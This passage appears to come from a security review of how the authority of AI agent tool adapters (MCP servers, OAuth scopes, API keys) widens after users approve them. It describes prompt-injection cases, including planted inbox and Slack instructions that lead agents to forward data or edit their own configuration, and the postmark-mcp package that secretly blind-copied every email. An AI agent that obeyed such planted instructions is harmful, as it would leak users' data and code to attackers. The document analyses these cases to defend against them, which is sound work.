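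Users will usually see a consent screen for each addition, but they may not read it carefully. A single screen may also cover more than the operation that triggered it, because the guidance recommends that servers include related scopes that "commonly work together" to avoid repeated logins. Additions that look harmless individually may also be dangerous in combination. Parkinson and colleagues point to agents that can read private data, are exposed to untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker's instruction in that text could make such an agent send the data out, even if the user had good reason to approve each permission.

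The specification also leaves a large gap. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules apply to servers that a client reaches over HTTP. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment in which they run. A regenerated adapter for a local server therefore inherits whatever credential the user already stored there.

### When an old scope covers new operations

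A provider can also widen a scope while the adapter, the token and the scope's name all stay the same. OAuth lets the authorization server define what each scope means. If the invoice service adds a `refundInvoice` operation and accepts `invoices.write` for it, every token that already carries `invoices.write` can issue refunds. Something similar happened outside OAuth when Google API keys gained access to Gemini. The Model Context Protocol's list of common mistakes includes "Silent scope semantic changes without versioning".

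Comparing scope names cannot detect this, so a reviewer needs to compare the operations each scope allows. Xu defines the authority footprint A(F) of a grant F as the union of M(s) over all scopes s in F, where M(s) is the set of operations that the vendor's table lists for scope s. When the provider adds refunds to `invoices.write`, F stays the same but A(F) gains an operation. A reviewer can notice the change only if someone kept a copy of the old table.

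Footprints also show when one grant is smaller than another. A grant is sufficient for a task if its footprint contains every operation in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that lies strictly inside its own. One might expect each task to have a single smallest grant, but reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has two minimal ones:

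| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it authorises | 286 | 565 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

Each scope authorises methods that the other does not, and Xu calls such grants incomparable. The last row is approximate because Xu inferred which methods make changes from their HTTP methods and names. The 61 methods counted as making changes under `cloud-platform.read-only` probably include some that only read. Even so, `bigquery` gives access to less and `cloud-platform.read-only` probably allows fewer changes, so which is safer depends on what the owner wants to prevent.

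### How often there is no smallest grant

To find out how common this is, Xu used Google's descriptions and the permission table for Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 and related services. The Graph table links 919 permissions to endpoints through 22,305 bindings. Each binding records that a permission authorises an endpoint in a particular mode, which depends on whether the application acts for a work user, for a personal user or under its own identity. Xu grouped related endpoints into tasks and listed every minimal grant for each task.

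In the two main Graph modes, 29.8% of 493 tasks and 30.7% of 450 tasks had no single smallest grant. The share was 33.3% in the personal-account mode, which had only 24 tasks, and 3.2% for Google tasks built from the methods of one resource. These figures are based on the published tables. Xu did not observe deployed agents, and an agent with a different mix of tasks would meet the problem more or less often.

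Microsoft Graph's permissions overlap without one containing the other. Often, an application can use either a coarse permission or a fine one that also covers a different part of the service. For example, an application that lists and creates OAuth permission grants under its own identity can use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which covers 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which covers 11. The second is much narrower but authorises something the first does not, so both are minimal. Microsoft could remove the conflict by offering a permission that covers only their overlap. Google's finer scopes probably explain its lower rate.

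Minimal grants for the same task can allow very different numbers of operations. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, the numbers are 248 and 12,247. An adapter can therefore gain thousands of operations by switching from one minimal grant to another, even though both versions pass a test for unnecessary permissions.

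### Labelling a scope change

A capability diff, which compares what two adapter versions can do, may have to label a scope change as "broader". The new footprint can be the same as the old one, contain it, lie inside it, or be incomparable with it. Suppose a regenerated adapter replaces `bigquery` with `cloud-platform.read-only`. The agent loses at least one method and gains at least 280, since the old scope covers at most 285 of the new scope's 565 methods. Both "broader" and "narrower" would be misleading, but this is still permission widening because the agent gains authority it lacked before. The diff should list the operations gained and lost.

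A single risk score would hide much of this. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, and the two permissions with 355 and 11 endpoints are both level 4. In the two main modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs had equal levels. So did about 61% of the pairs in which one footprint contained the other, so the scale often fails to separate two permissions even when one is broader. A diff that reported only changes in level would miss most of these widenings.

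More detailed scores can contradict each other. Xu ranked grants by how many operations they allow, how many of those operations change something, how many services they cover and whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures disagreed about which grant was smaller for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, and for 23.4% and 15.7% in the two main Graph modes. The diff can show the scores, but a person has to decide which risk matters more.

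Missing information can also make a footprint misleading. The tables list operations but not which files or accounts a token covers, so two grants with the same footprint can reach different data. The Graph table also does not record when an operation needs two permissions together.

### When a model chooses the scopes

An AI model that regenerates an adapter may have to choose among these grants itself. Xu tested six frontier models from different vendors on closed lists of options. When the models saw only permission names, and every option was minimal, they picked the one with the fewest operations in 54.6% of 588 decisions and the one with the most in 20.6%. When Xu added the number of operations for each option, they picked the narrowest 79.9% of the time. Three models then chose it almost every time, and the other three chose it 53.1% to 76.5% of the time.

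A second test mixed minimal grants with needlessly large ones and told the models to choose the grant with the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time but the narrowest one only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen grant on all four measures and better on at least one. The models are therefore good at avoiding plainly excessive permissions but much less reliable at choosing among the remaining grants. These tests do not measure how often a model would request too much if it wrote the list of scopes itself.

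The models were also inconsistent. When Xu repeated a sample of the choices five times with some randomness in the output, the models gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases. If a maintainer lets a model choose scopes at each regeneration, the adapter's permissions could change even when the API has not. Storing the approved scopes and giving them to the generator as a fixed input would prevent that.

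## Reported cases of authority growing after approval

The best-documented case of a credential gaining authority while its user's code stayed the same involves Google's API keys. The case became public in February 2026.

### Google Maps keys that could call Gemini

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to a service. Developers who put a Google map on a website had to put the key in the page, where any visitor could read it. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a report for the company Truffle Security, Leon points out that Google had told developers for years that this was safe. The key only identified the project that Google should bill, so these developers had agreed to publish little more than an account number.

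Google later launched the Gemini API, which gives programs access to its AI models, and let it accept the same keys. Each key belongs to a project, which groups a customer's Google services. An unrestricted key works for every API enabled in its project, and new keys were unrestricted by default. If someone at a company enabled Gemini in the same project for a prototype, the old Maps key on the company's website could call Gemini too, even though the key, the web page and its code had not changed.

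When someone enabled Gemini, Google gave no warning about existing keys, showed no confirmation dialog and sent the key's owner no email. Google's console warned about "unauthorized use" when someone created an unrestricted key, but a developer making a key for a public map had little reason to think it would one day give access to private files.

Anyone could copy such a key from the page and use it to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, run up charges or exhaust the owner's quota. Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 tebibytes of public web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

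Willison (2026) notes that Truffle Security verified the keys by using them to request Gemini's list of models. This shows that the keys worked, but not how many of the projects held private files.

The evidence of actual losses is weaker. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats developers' own reports of charges, including one of $82,000 within 48 hours and another of $1 million. Some of the keys may have been ordinary Gemini keys that leaked, in which case their permissions had not widened.

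Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google answered that the behavior was intended. That answer has some logic, since an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every enabled API and customers could have restricted theirs. Leon replies that the order of events matters, because the developer published the key on Google's advice while it was harmless, and it became sensitive afterwards. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after Truffle Security had sent examples from Google's own websites. By 12 December, Google had started to block the exposed keys from Gemini.

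The general fix came in stages during 2026:

- On 7 May, Gemini began to block unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time.
- On 28 May, Google AI Studio, the company's site for Gemini developers, began to issue a new type of key for all new requests. It acts under a specific service account and by default works only with Gemini.
- On 19 June, according to Google, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys altogether.

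Since the June change, enabling Gemini no longer turns an unrestricted Maps key into a Gemini key, which closes the route that Truffle Security found. Google's *Using Gemini API keys* also announced that Gemini would reject all keys of the old type, even restricted ones, in September 2026. But Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that Google had removed the announcement by 26 September. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide based on Google's documentation and last updated on 29 November, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. Google may have postponed the full cutoff, so old keys that explicitly allow Gemini may still work.

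The fix also covers only Gemini. Abbi Labs warns that an old unrestricted key works for APIs that someone enables later, so the same thing could happen with another Google service. New keys are less exposed because Google's console no longer allows people to create entirely unrestricted ones, but their restrictions can still be loose. Yankulin writes in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* that a key created through Firebase can use 24 APIs, most of which a typical website probably doesn't need.

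At first, the tools of an AI agent with a Maps adapter would still have sent requests only to Maps. But if a maintainer had regenerated the adapter with Gemini operations included, those operations would have worked immediately with the old key.

### Ordinary releases that added powerful arguments

Adapters also gain authority through normal feature releases. Besides the `shell` argument in Desktop Commander, Ameur and colleagues verified changes by hand in MCP servers for four other services. The possible misuses in this table are inferred from what the services do, and nobody has reported them as incidents.

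| Service | What the release changed | What the agent can now choose | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecrawl, which collects web pages | Added `webhookUrl` | An address to which the service posts data | Collected pages go to an attacker |
| GitLab, which hosts code | Added `target_project_id` | The project that receives a proposed code change | Private code appears in a project with more readers |
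| Sentry, which collects error reports from software | Added `regionUrl` | The regional server that the tool contacts | Requests go to a host that Sentry doesn't run |
| Notion | Opened the `parent` object to undeclared fields | Other ways to specify where a page belongs | A page lands somewhere that no policy anticipated |

In each case, the user had approved a tool with a narrower set of arguments. The new version still accepted all the old calls, so nothing broke. The maintainers may have mentioned the additions in release notes, but someone approving tools in an AI client has no particular reason to read those. When Ameur and colleagues replayed these upgrades using the recorded tool lists, a rule that only checked backward compatibility accepted every one.

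The maintainers had added useful features, so there was also nothing to fix. A large crawl can take a while, and a webhook saves the client from repeatedly checking whether it has finished. Developers on GitLab often work in a copy of a project and then propose their changes to the original, which requires naming a different target. Sentry stores customers' data in different regions, so a tool may need to specify which one to contact.

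The input schema doesn't show how much authority an argument adds, because that depends on the handler's code. If Sentry's handler accepts only Sentry's own addresses, `regionUrl` just lets the agent choose between regions. If it accepts any address and attaches the access token, an attacker who can steer the agent could steal the token. The same argument can also be added to many tools. Ameur and colleagues describe an error-tracking server, evidently Sentry's, that added a region address to 15 tools.

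GitLab's argument seems less dangerous to the code, because someone with permission in the target project normally still has to accept the proposed change. The larger risk is that people who can read the target project could see code from a project they cannot open.

The Notion change is the hardest to notice because it adds no named argument. If the handler passes on undeclared fields and Notion's API acts on them, the agent can now set options that no reviewer could have seen in the tool definition.

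Ameur and colleagues also staged an attack to check that letting a tool argument accept more values can do harm. They built a server with a tool called `send_report`, which at first could send reports only to a team's address. They then widened the permitted destinations and planted a message in the server's inbox with instructions to forward reports to an outsider. When the client accepted the new definition without asking for approval, the report was sent to the outsider. The agent was a script that always followed the planted instructions, so the test shows that the client and server allow the attack, but it doesn't measure how often a language model would follow them.

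### An approval tied to a name in Cursor

In two security incidents from 2025, an approval carried over to something the user had never approved, though neither incident involved regeneration.

The first case concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A project can contain a configuration file, `mcp.json`, that lists the MCP servers to use and the command that starts each one. When a user opened a shared project with such a file, Cursor prompted them to approve the server.

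Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor's process for approving servers could be abused. The security company Tenable explains that Cursor linked the approval to the server's name rather than to the contents of its configuration. Someone could therefore add a harmless server to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the name. Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

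The attacker needed permission to change the shared project, or some way to write files on the victim's computer. With either, the attacker could run any command on that computer. According to Check Point, which did the research, the command would run every time the victim opened the project. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* gives it 8.8.

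Check Point reported the vulnerability to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and they released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor now asks for approval after any change to an MCP configuration, even an added space. The release notes did not mention the security fix, so users who read them would not have learned that their earlier approvals had been unsafe.

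The fix works well for changes to the configuration file but doesn't obviously help with a regenerated adapter. If a configuration names a package without a version number, as Notion's recommended settings do, the file stays the same when the maintainer publishes a new release, so a check of its contents wouldn't prompt the user. Catching that change would also require tying the approval to the package version or the tool definitions.

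Tenable also describes a related flaw, CurXecute, that could let an attacker change the configuration through the agent itself. The attacker would post a crafted message in Slack, and an agent connected to Slack would read it and add a command to Cursor's global `mcp.json`. Cursor would run the command before the user could reject the edit. An agent that can write to its own configuration can thus gain authority without a new adapter release.

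### A hidden copy of every email

The `postmark-mcp` package let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. It was an unofficial package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and its early versions did what users expected. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that version 1.0.16 had added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address.

Users who upgraded got no notice of this change. The agent called the same tool for the same purpose, and the intended recipient received the email but could not see the blind copy. The outsider could read whatever the agent sent, which might include invoices, internal messages or password reset links.

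A narrower credential would not have helped much, because Postmark's API accepts blind copies as part of an ordinary request to send an email. Any key that let the agent send email also allowed the hidden copy. Comparing the tool's input schemas would not have revealed the copy either, because the new address was in the handler. A reviewer could have found it by comparing the two versions of the code or by looking at the requests the adapter sent.

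The package was later taken off npm, but copies already installed stayed in place. Users had to remove those themselves and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

### No documented link to regeneration

None of the people who reported these cases traced the problem to a regenerated adapter. Google's keys gained access because of how Google's projects work, with no adapter involved. The Cursor attack replaced a command in a configuration file, and the line in `postmark-mcp` looks like it was added deliberately.

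Notion's change comes closest to permissions widening through regeneration. Notion's open-source server generates its tools from an OpenAPI file. If the change was in that server, the `parent` object may have opened because someone edited the file or because the conversion code changed, and in either case a generator would have produced the new tool definition. But the maintainers could also have opened the object on purpose, and the schema would look the same.

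These cases are good evidence that authority can grow after approval through a credential, an argument, a configuration or a hidden effect, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Truffle Security found 2,863 keys in one crawl, but the count doesn't give a rate without the total number of Google keys in that crawl. Ameur and colleagues chose the examples they replayed because those were clear widenings. Researchers also have little reason to report an upgrade that changed nothing important, and widenings that nobody notices go unreported. Estimating the rate requires going through the release histories of many adapters, including the uneventful ones.

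## Defining when a new version has more authority

Estimating how often adapters widen requires a test for whether a new version of a tool gives the agent more authority than the old one. Developers already test whether an update breaks existing programs, but that test can miss added authority. For example, the update from Desktop Commander 0.1.34 to 0.1.35, which added a `shell` argument to `execute_command`, passed that test but gave the agent more authority.

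### Compatibility and widening

Desktop Commander's release notes, *github wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present the choice of shell as a new feature. One example call contains only a command, which runs in the user's default shell, while another also specifies `/bin/zsh`. According to the notes, Windows users can now switch easily between PowerShell and Command Prompt.

Glama's *execute_command*, a directory entry for a copy of the server, lists an input schema with the new argument. In a more compact layout, it is:

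```
{ "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["command", "timeout_ms"],
  "properties": {
    "command":    { "type": "string" },
    "timeout_ms": { "type": "number" },
    "shell":      { "type": "string" } } }
```

Version 0.1.34 had the same closed object (`additionalProperties` is false) without the `shell` line.

Let [S] be the set of calls that a schema S accepts. A new schema S′ is backward compatible with S when [S] ⊆ [S′], so every call the old version accepted is still valid. Desktop Commander's update meets this condition but undermines restrictions written for one interpreter. A user who blocked `rm`, which deletes files in Unix shells, might not have blocked `del`, the equivalent in Command Prompt.

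Reversing the test to require [S′] ⊆ [S] would ensure that the new version accepts no call that the old one rejected. This would catch `shell`, but it does not check what happens when a call omits an argument. Suppose a closed schema has an optional `region` field that defaults to `eu`, and the new version deletes the field. Every call the new version accepts was also valid before, but a call without a region used to go to the European server, and now the server can send it anywhere. When Ameur and colleagues tried the reversed test on two sets of generated schema changes, it missed 44 widenings.

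### The SchemaCaps definition

SchemaCaps, the method Ameur and colleagues propose, therefore compares effective values. An argument's effective value is the value in the call or, if the call omits it, the default declared in the schema. If there is neither, the effective value is ⊥, meaning "server decides". SchemaCaps distinguishes ⊥ from an empty string and from an explicit `null` because a server may treat all three differently.

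A schema's coordinates are the places where a call can carry a value. Each declared argument is a coordinate, including nested ones such as the path of each file in a list. Each object also has one coordinate for all the undeclared fields it accepts.

Let K be the set of coordinates that matter for authority. K contains the authority-bearing arguments, including any without a label, and all extra coordinates for undeclared fields.

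The projection π_K[S] is what remains after taking every call that S accepts and keeping only the effective values of the coordinates in K. It is a set of combinations, such as "this command with that shell". The change from S to S′ is non-amplifying if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S].

A new version widens a tool's authority if its schema allows any combination of effective values that the old schema did not. In Desktop Commander, the only effective value of `shell` under the old schema was ⊥. The new schema also allows any string, so the single value `/bin/zsh` is enough to show that the tool's authority has widened.

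This table applies the definition to five small changes in an invented tool that exports invoices. In each row, the rest of the schema stays the same.

| Change | Old schema | New schema | Do all old calls work? | Does authority widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New field on a closed object | Only `month` | `month` and optional `email_to` | Yes | Yes |
| Opened object | `additionalProperties: false` | `additionalProperties: true` | Yes | Yes |
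| Widened enum (list of permitted values) | `account`: `test` | `account`: `test` or `live` | Yes | Yes |
| Changed default | `visibility`: `private` or `public`, default `private` | Same values, default `public` | Yes | Not by the definition |
| Field becomes required | `approver` optional | `approver` required | No | No |

The new `email_to` field works like `shell`. Its effective value could previously only be ⊥, but now it can be any address. Opening the object to undeclared fields adds no named argument, but it widens the extra coordinate for those fields.

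The changed default does not add authority under the definition. A call could already set `visibility` to `public`, so both values were in the old projection and the new schema adds no combination. Ameur and colleagues nevertheless list changed defaults among the changes that amplify authority, and their algorithm stops for them, so it is stricter than the definition here. This is sensible, because if a model omits the argument, the call would now publish the invoice.

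Making `approver` required breaks old calls that left it out, but it only takes options away from the agent. Adding a new required field to a closed object breaks every old call and also lets the agent send values it couldn't send before. Making a required field optional can also widen authority, since it lets the agent leave the decision to the server.

### How the algorithm checks an update

When a user approves a tool, the SchemaCaps client records the server's identity, the tool, a hash of its schema and any policy the user set. If the server later offers a new schema, the client goes through these checks:

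1. If the server's identity has changed, it suspends the tool.
2. If someone has relabelled a previously recorded argument as harmless, it suspends the tool.
3. If the tool's hints have become more alarming, for example because the tool is no longer marked read-only, it suspends the tool.
4. If the schema is identical, it accepts the update. Changes to the title or description therefore pass.
5. If the old schema links arguments to one another, or contains a reference the client cannot resolve, it suspends the tool.
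6. For each coordinate not marked harmless, it looks for specific kinds of widening. These are a new field on a closed object, an object that has been opened, a field that has become optional or now accepts `null`, a changed default, and the removal of a field that was required or had a default. It also looks for a newly declared field that accepts values the old schema didn't allow in undeclared fields.
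7. For each of the same coordinates, it asks a separate program, the checker, whether all the new values were allowed before. Any answer other than yes suspends the tool.
8. If nothing has suspended the tool, the client records the new schema and adds a signed entry to its log.

In the table above, the new field, the opened object and the changed default would fail at step 6, and the widened enum would fail at step 7. The required `approver` would pass.

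A suspended tool stays unavailable until the user approves the new version or tightens the policy. The user can also refuse the new version. In the meantime, the client keeps comparing later releases with the schema it last accepted, so if the maintainer reverses the widening, the client can restore the tool without prompting the user.

### Arguments that depend on one another

The algorithm examines one coordinate at a time, but the definition is about combinations of coordinates, so the two can give different results. Ameur and colleagues show this with a schema that requires either `id` or `full_path`. Suppose a tool that deletes a project requires the caller to identify it by one of these arguments, and the new version requires neither.

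| | `full_path` given | `full_path` omitted |
|---|---|---|
| **`id` given** | Accepted by both versions | Accepted by both versions |
| **`id` omitted** | Accepted by both versions | Accepted only by the new version |

The agent can now omit both `id` and `full_path` and leave the server to decide which project to delete. Checking each parameter separately would miss this change, because callers could always omit either one if they gave the other.

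Checking each argument separately is safe if the old schema satisfies the product condition, meaning that it accepted every combination of individually permitted values. If every value the new version permits was also permitted before, the old version must have accepted every combination the new one accepts. The old schema in the example fails the condition because it allowed a call to omit `id` or `full_path`, but not both.

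The client looks for keywords that can link arguments, such as `anyOf`, `if` and `not`, rather than calculating all the combinations. It suspends the tool if one of these keywords appears in a relevant place. This will sometimes interrupt the user over a harmless change to a complicated schema.

### When the checker cannot decide

Step 7 depends on schema inclusion, which is whether one schema accepts everything that another accepts. No program can decide this for every pair of schemas. Suppose the old schema accepts only strings that match a pattern, and the new one accepts all strings. This is a widening unless the pattern already matched every string. JSON Schema uses the same pattern notation as JavaScript, and Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Witness Generation for Classical JSON Schema* that it is undecidable whether a pattern in this notation matches every string.

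Real schemas rarely need the troublesome patterns. In the earlier *Witness Generation for JSON Schema* (2022), Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues translated more than 97% of the distinct patterns in their collection into standard regular expressions, for which the question is decidable. If schemas use only patterns of this kind and avoid the `uniqueItems` keyword, a program can always decide inclusion, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with schema size.

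SchemaCaps uses an existing checker, jsonsubschema. In *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019), Habib, Shinnar and colleagues reported that it could decide most of 8,548 pairs of real schemas and was always correct when it did. However, Ameur and colleagues found that in 4 of 17 probes it wrongly found the new schema no broader than the old one, when an argument previously limited to either true or false could now take both values. Because of this error, an update could have let an agent switch on a forbidden option without anyone being asked.

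They changed their client to rewrite such arguments as explicit lists of values before calling the checker. If the checker reports that a changed schema accepts nothing the old one rejects, the client also spends up to two seconds generating random values that the new schema accepts, looking for one that the old schema rejects. Out of 314 generated pairs in which the new schema did accept something the old one rejected, jsonsubschema alone missed 37. Rewriting the arguments reduced this to 9, and the random search caught those 9. The search gives less assurance for large schemas, where a single bad value may be much harder to find by chance.

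The checker can also return "unknown", which SchemaCaps treats as a no. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that jsonsubschema applies a limited set of rules and gets stuck when none applies. It doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves, and it handles negation only in simple cases. The paper's own algorithm is complete for standard patterns, except for `uniqueItems`, and is as efficient as the rules wherever they can prove inclusion. A client that used this algorithm should get fewer unknown answers and interrupt the user less often.

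When inclusion fails, Attouche and colleagues' method also produces a value that one schema accepts and the other doesn't. A client could use that value to show an example call in the permission prompt, such as `execute_command` with `/bin/zsh`, which is much easier for the user to judge than two versions of a schema.

### What Ameur and colleagues proved and what they tested

Ameur and colleagues wrote part of their argument in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The 117-line proof covers the definition, the product condition and a result about series of updates. Let Auth(S, P) be the calls that schema S accepts and the user's policy P allows. If a client accepts every update from S₀ to Sₙ without asking, and the labels on arguments stay the same, then

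π_K Auth(Sₙ, P) ⊆ π_K Auth(S₀, P).

If each version's combinations lie within those of the version before, the last version's combinations must lie within those of the first. A provider therefore cannot gradually widen a tool through a series of updates that each pass.

The proof assumes that all these inclusions hold. In practice the client relies on the checker to verify them, and nobody has proved the checker correct. The proof also uses a fixed set of coordinates, while real updates add and remove arguments. Ameur and colleagues argue on paper that their treatment of new arguments, undeclared fields and effective values is right, and test it with 48 regression tests.

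They also built a benchmark whose correct answers they could work out without the checker. They generated schemas with small sets of possible values, changed them and listed every possible call. They discarded changes with more than 150,000 possible values. Of the 600 changes left, 330 widened authority.

In the benchmark, the version of the rule that Ameur and colleagues had submitted for peer review silently accepted 27 of the 330 widenings. In 24 of them, the update had removed a field that was required or had a default, as in the `region` example. In the other three, the old schema limited undeclared fields to certain kinds of values, and the update declared a field that accepted values outside those limits. Their earlier audit of the rule's decisions on real releases couldn't have caught the 24 because it overlooked removed fields in the same way.

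Step 6 now checks for both kinds of change. The corrected rule caught all 330 widenings in the first generated set and all 333 in a second, of which the earlier version had missed 33. It also stopped for 123 of the 270 changes in the first set that widened nothing. A compatibility check would have missed 272 of the 330 widenings in that set.

These results are strong evidence that the two known errors are gone, but weaker evidence that no others remain. The same generator produced both sets, using 15 kinds of schema change that Ameur and colleagues chose, so any kind of widening they didn't think of would be absent from both.

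### The same question for access policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long run a similar comparison on access policies, which specify who may do what with a customer's cloud resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the AWS tool Zelkova, which translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova then gives the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the new policy allows no request that the old one would deny, it grants nothing extra.

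Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course. Under policy X, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, so replacing Y with X would be safe. Replacing X with Y would let strangers read the exam and the answers and let students open other files, such as the class roster. Someone skimming policy Y might well notice that students cannot read the answers and overlook how much the rest of it allows.

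Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether the first is more permissive than the second, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It returns "unknown" if it encounters something it cannot handle or runs out of time. Comparing policies is hard in theory because they can contain wildcards, but in 2018 Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds.

AWS customers can use Zelkova to check whether an edited policy grants new access. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets users start and stop only virtual machines labeled with their name as owner. The new policy allows the same two actions but drops the ownership condition, so it fails the check. Comparing only the actions would not reveal this change, just as comparing tool names would not reveal a new argument.

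According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check also fails in the rare cases where it cannot determine whether a policy grants new access. SchemaCaps does the same. This is the right choice for a check that guards permissions, because spending a little time on a needless question is better than leaving the agent with authority nobody approved.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) applies the comparison to agents. It checks each tool call against a policy, which is a set of rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the proposed policy P′ is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change, including one that removes some calls and adds others, is an expansion and needs approval.

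In their main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes access to the inbox and to Slack, which is an expansion. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts Slack messages to that name, which is a narrowing. One inbox message contains an attacker's instruction to forward everything to an outside address. Even if this leads the model to propose access to `send_email`, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, so it cannot take effect without approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that between approvals the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink.

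On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and its narrow first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. The test automatically approved every expansion, so it provides little evidence of how well people would judge the requests.

Neither comparison of policies would have detected the change in Desktop Commander, because the user's policy stayed the same. Under Shi and colleagues' definition of A(P), a rule that restricts only `command` permits any value of `shell`, so the policy already allowed the new calls before the tool could accept them. SchemaCaps compares schemas and would not detect a user's policy becoming looser, so a client needs to compare both policies and schemas.

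AWS offers a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call unless a policy written in the Cedar language allows it. A companion AWS tool compares two sets of Cedar policies much as Zelkova does. If an adapter gains a tool, the gateway should keep blocking calls to it until someone writes a policy that allows them. If an existing tool gains an argument, an old policy that doesn't mention the argument may still allow calls that use it.

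Even checking each part separately may not be enough. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a storage folder that trusts another company's account, while that account gives one of its roles access to the folder. The role can read the folder even though the folder's policy doesn't mention it. Analysing the two policies separately and combining the answers gives the wrong result, so AWS built a model of how the policies work together. An adapter's schema, its token and the user's policy also jointly determine what an agent can do, and none of the methods described here models all three.

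### Changed behaviour behind the same schema

SchemaCaps accepts an identical schema at step 4 even if the code behind it has changed. Ameur and colleagues prove a result about the effects of calls, but they assume that the server never does more than the arguments permit. The hidden copy in `postmark-mcp` violated this assumption, and a better checker would not have helped.

Research on object capabilities has terms for this gap. In an object-capability system, a program can act only on objects it holds references to. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) describes permission as the right to use an object directly, and authority as also including the ability to reach objects without a direct link to them. An input schema describes the calls an agent may make directly, but the effects of those calls depend on the handler and the service it contacts,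 as in the upgrades that Kim and Kang compare.

Settings stored on the server cause a similar problem. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander also introduced a `defaultShell` setting, which determines which shell runs a command if the call names none. SchemaCaps records the omitted argument as ⊥ whether the setting is `bash` or PowerShell. The release notes show how to change the setting with `set_config_value`. A user who refused the new `shell` argument but approved `set_config_value` would still have let the agent choose its interpreter, in two calls instead of one.

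An attacker who knows the rule can also combine a hidden change with a visible one that looks safe. If a release makes an argument required and alters the handler too, SchemaCaps accepts it silently. Pinning the schema would at least have prompted the user for approval, though the user would have seen only the harmless change.

A tool's behaviour can change without a new release. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools returned responses that differed from those at the start, although every server still reported its original version. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its responses should change. The other six may not have gained any authority either, since a response can also change because the underlying data has changed.

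## How often published adapters change and widen

Ameur and colleagues also applied their definition of widening to the release histories of real MCP servers. Most of the backward-compatible schema changes they found widened something, but far fewer gave the agent an argument that clearly carries authority. Three other studies cover many more servers in less detail, and all four studies define a change differently.

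### Schema changes in 604 releases

Ameur and colleagues sampled two groups of packages released between January 2025 and September 2026. One group is the MCP project's official reference servers. The other is the most downloaded third-party servers on npm that run on the user's machine and list their tools without a valid login. The researchers took at most 20 releases per package, installed each release with the dependencies available on its publication date, and requested its tool list. Of 657 releases, 604 returned one. These came from 39 packages and formed 565 pairs of successive releases.

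In this study, a change is one tool that appears in both releases of a pair with a different input schema, so a release that alters 30 tools counts as 30 changes. There were 1,197 changes. In 580 of them every old call still worked, and 412 of those 580 (71%) widened the schema somewhere. This is how often each kind of widening occurred among the 580:

| What the new schema allows | Tools affected |
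|---|---|
| A new field on an object that used to reject unlisted fields | 167 |
| More values for an existing field | 134 |
| Unlisted fields on an object that used to reject them | 129 |
| Leaving out a field that used to be required | 45 |
| Any value for a field that the schema no longer describes | 33 |
| `null` for a field that used to reject it | 21 |
| Unlisted fields inside a newly added object | 17 |
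| A different declared default | 1 |

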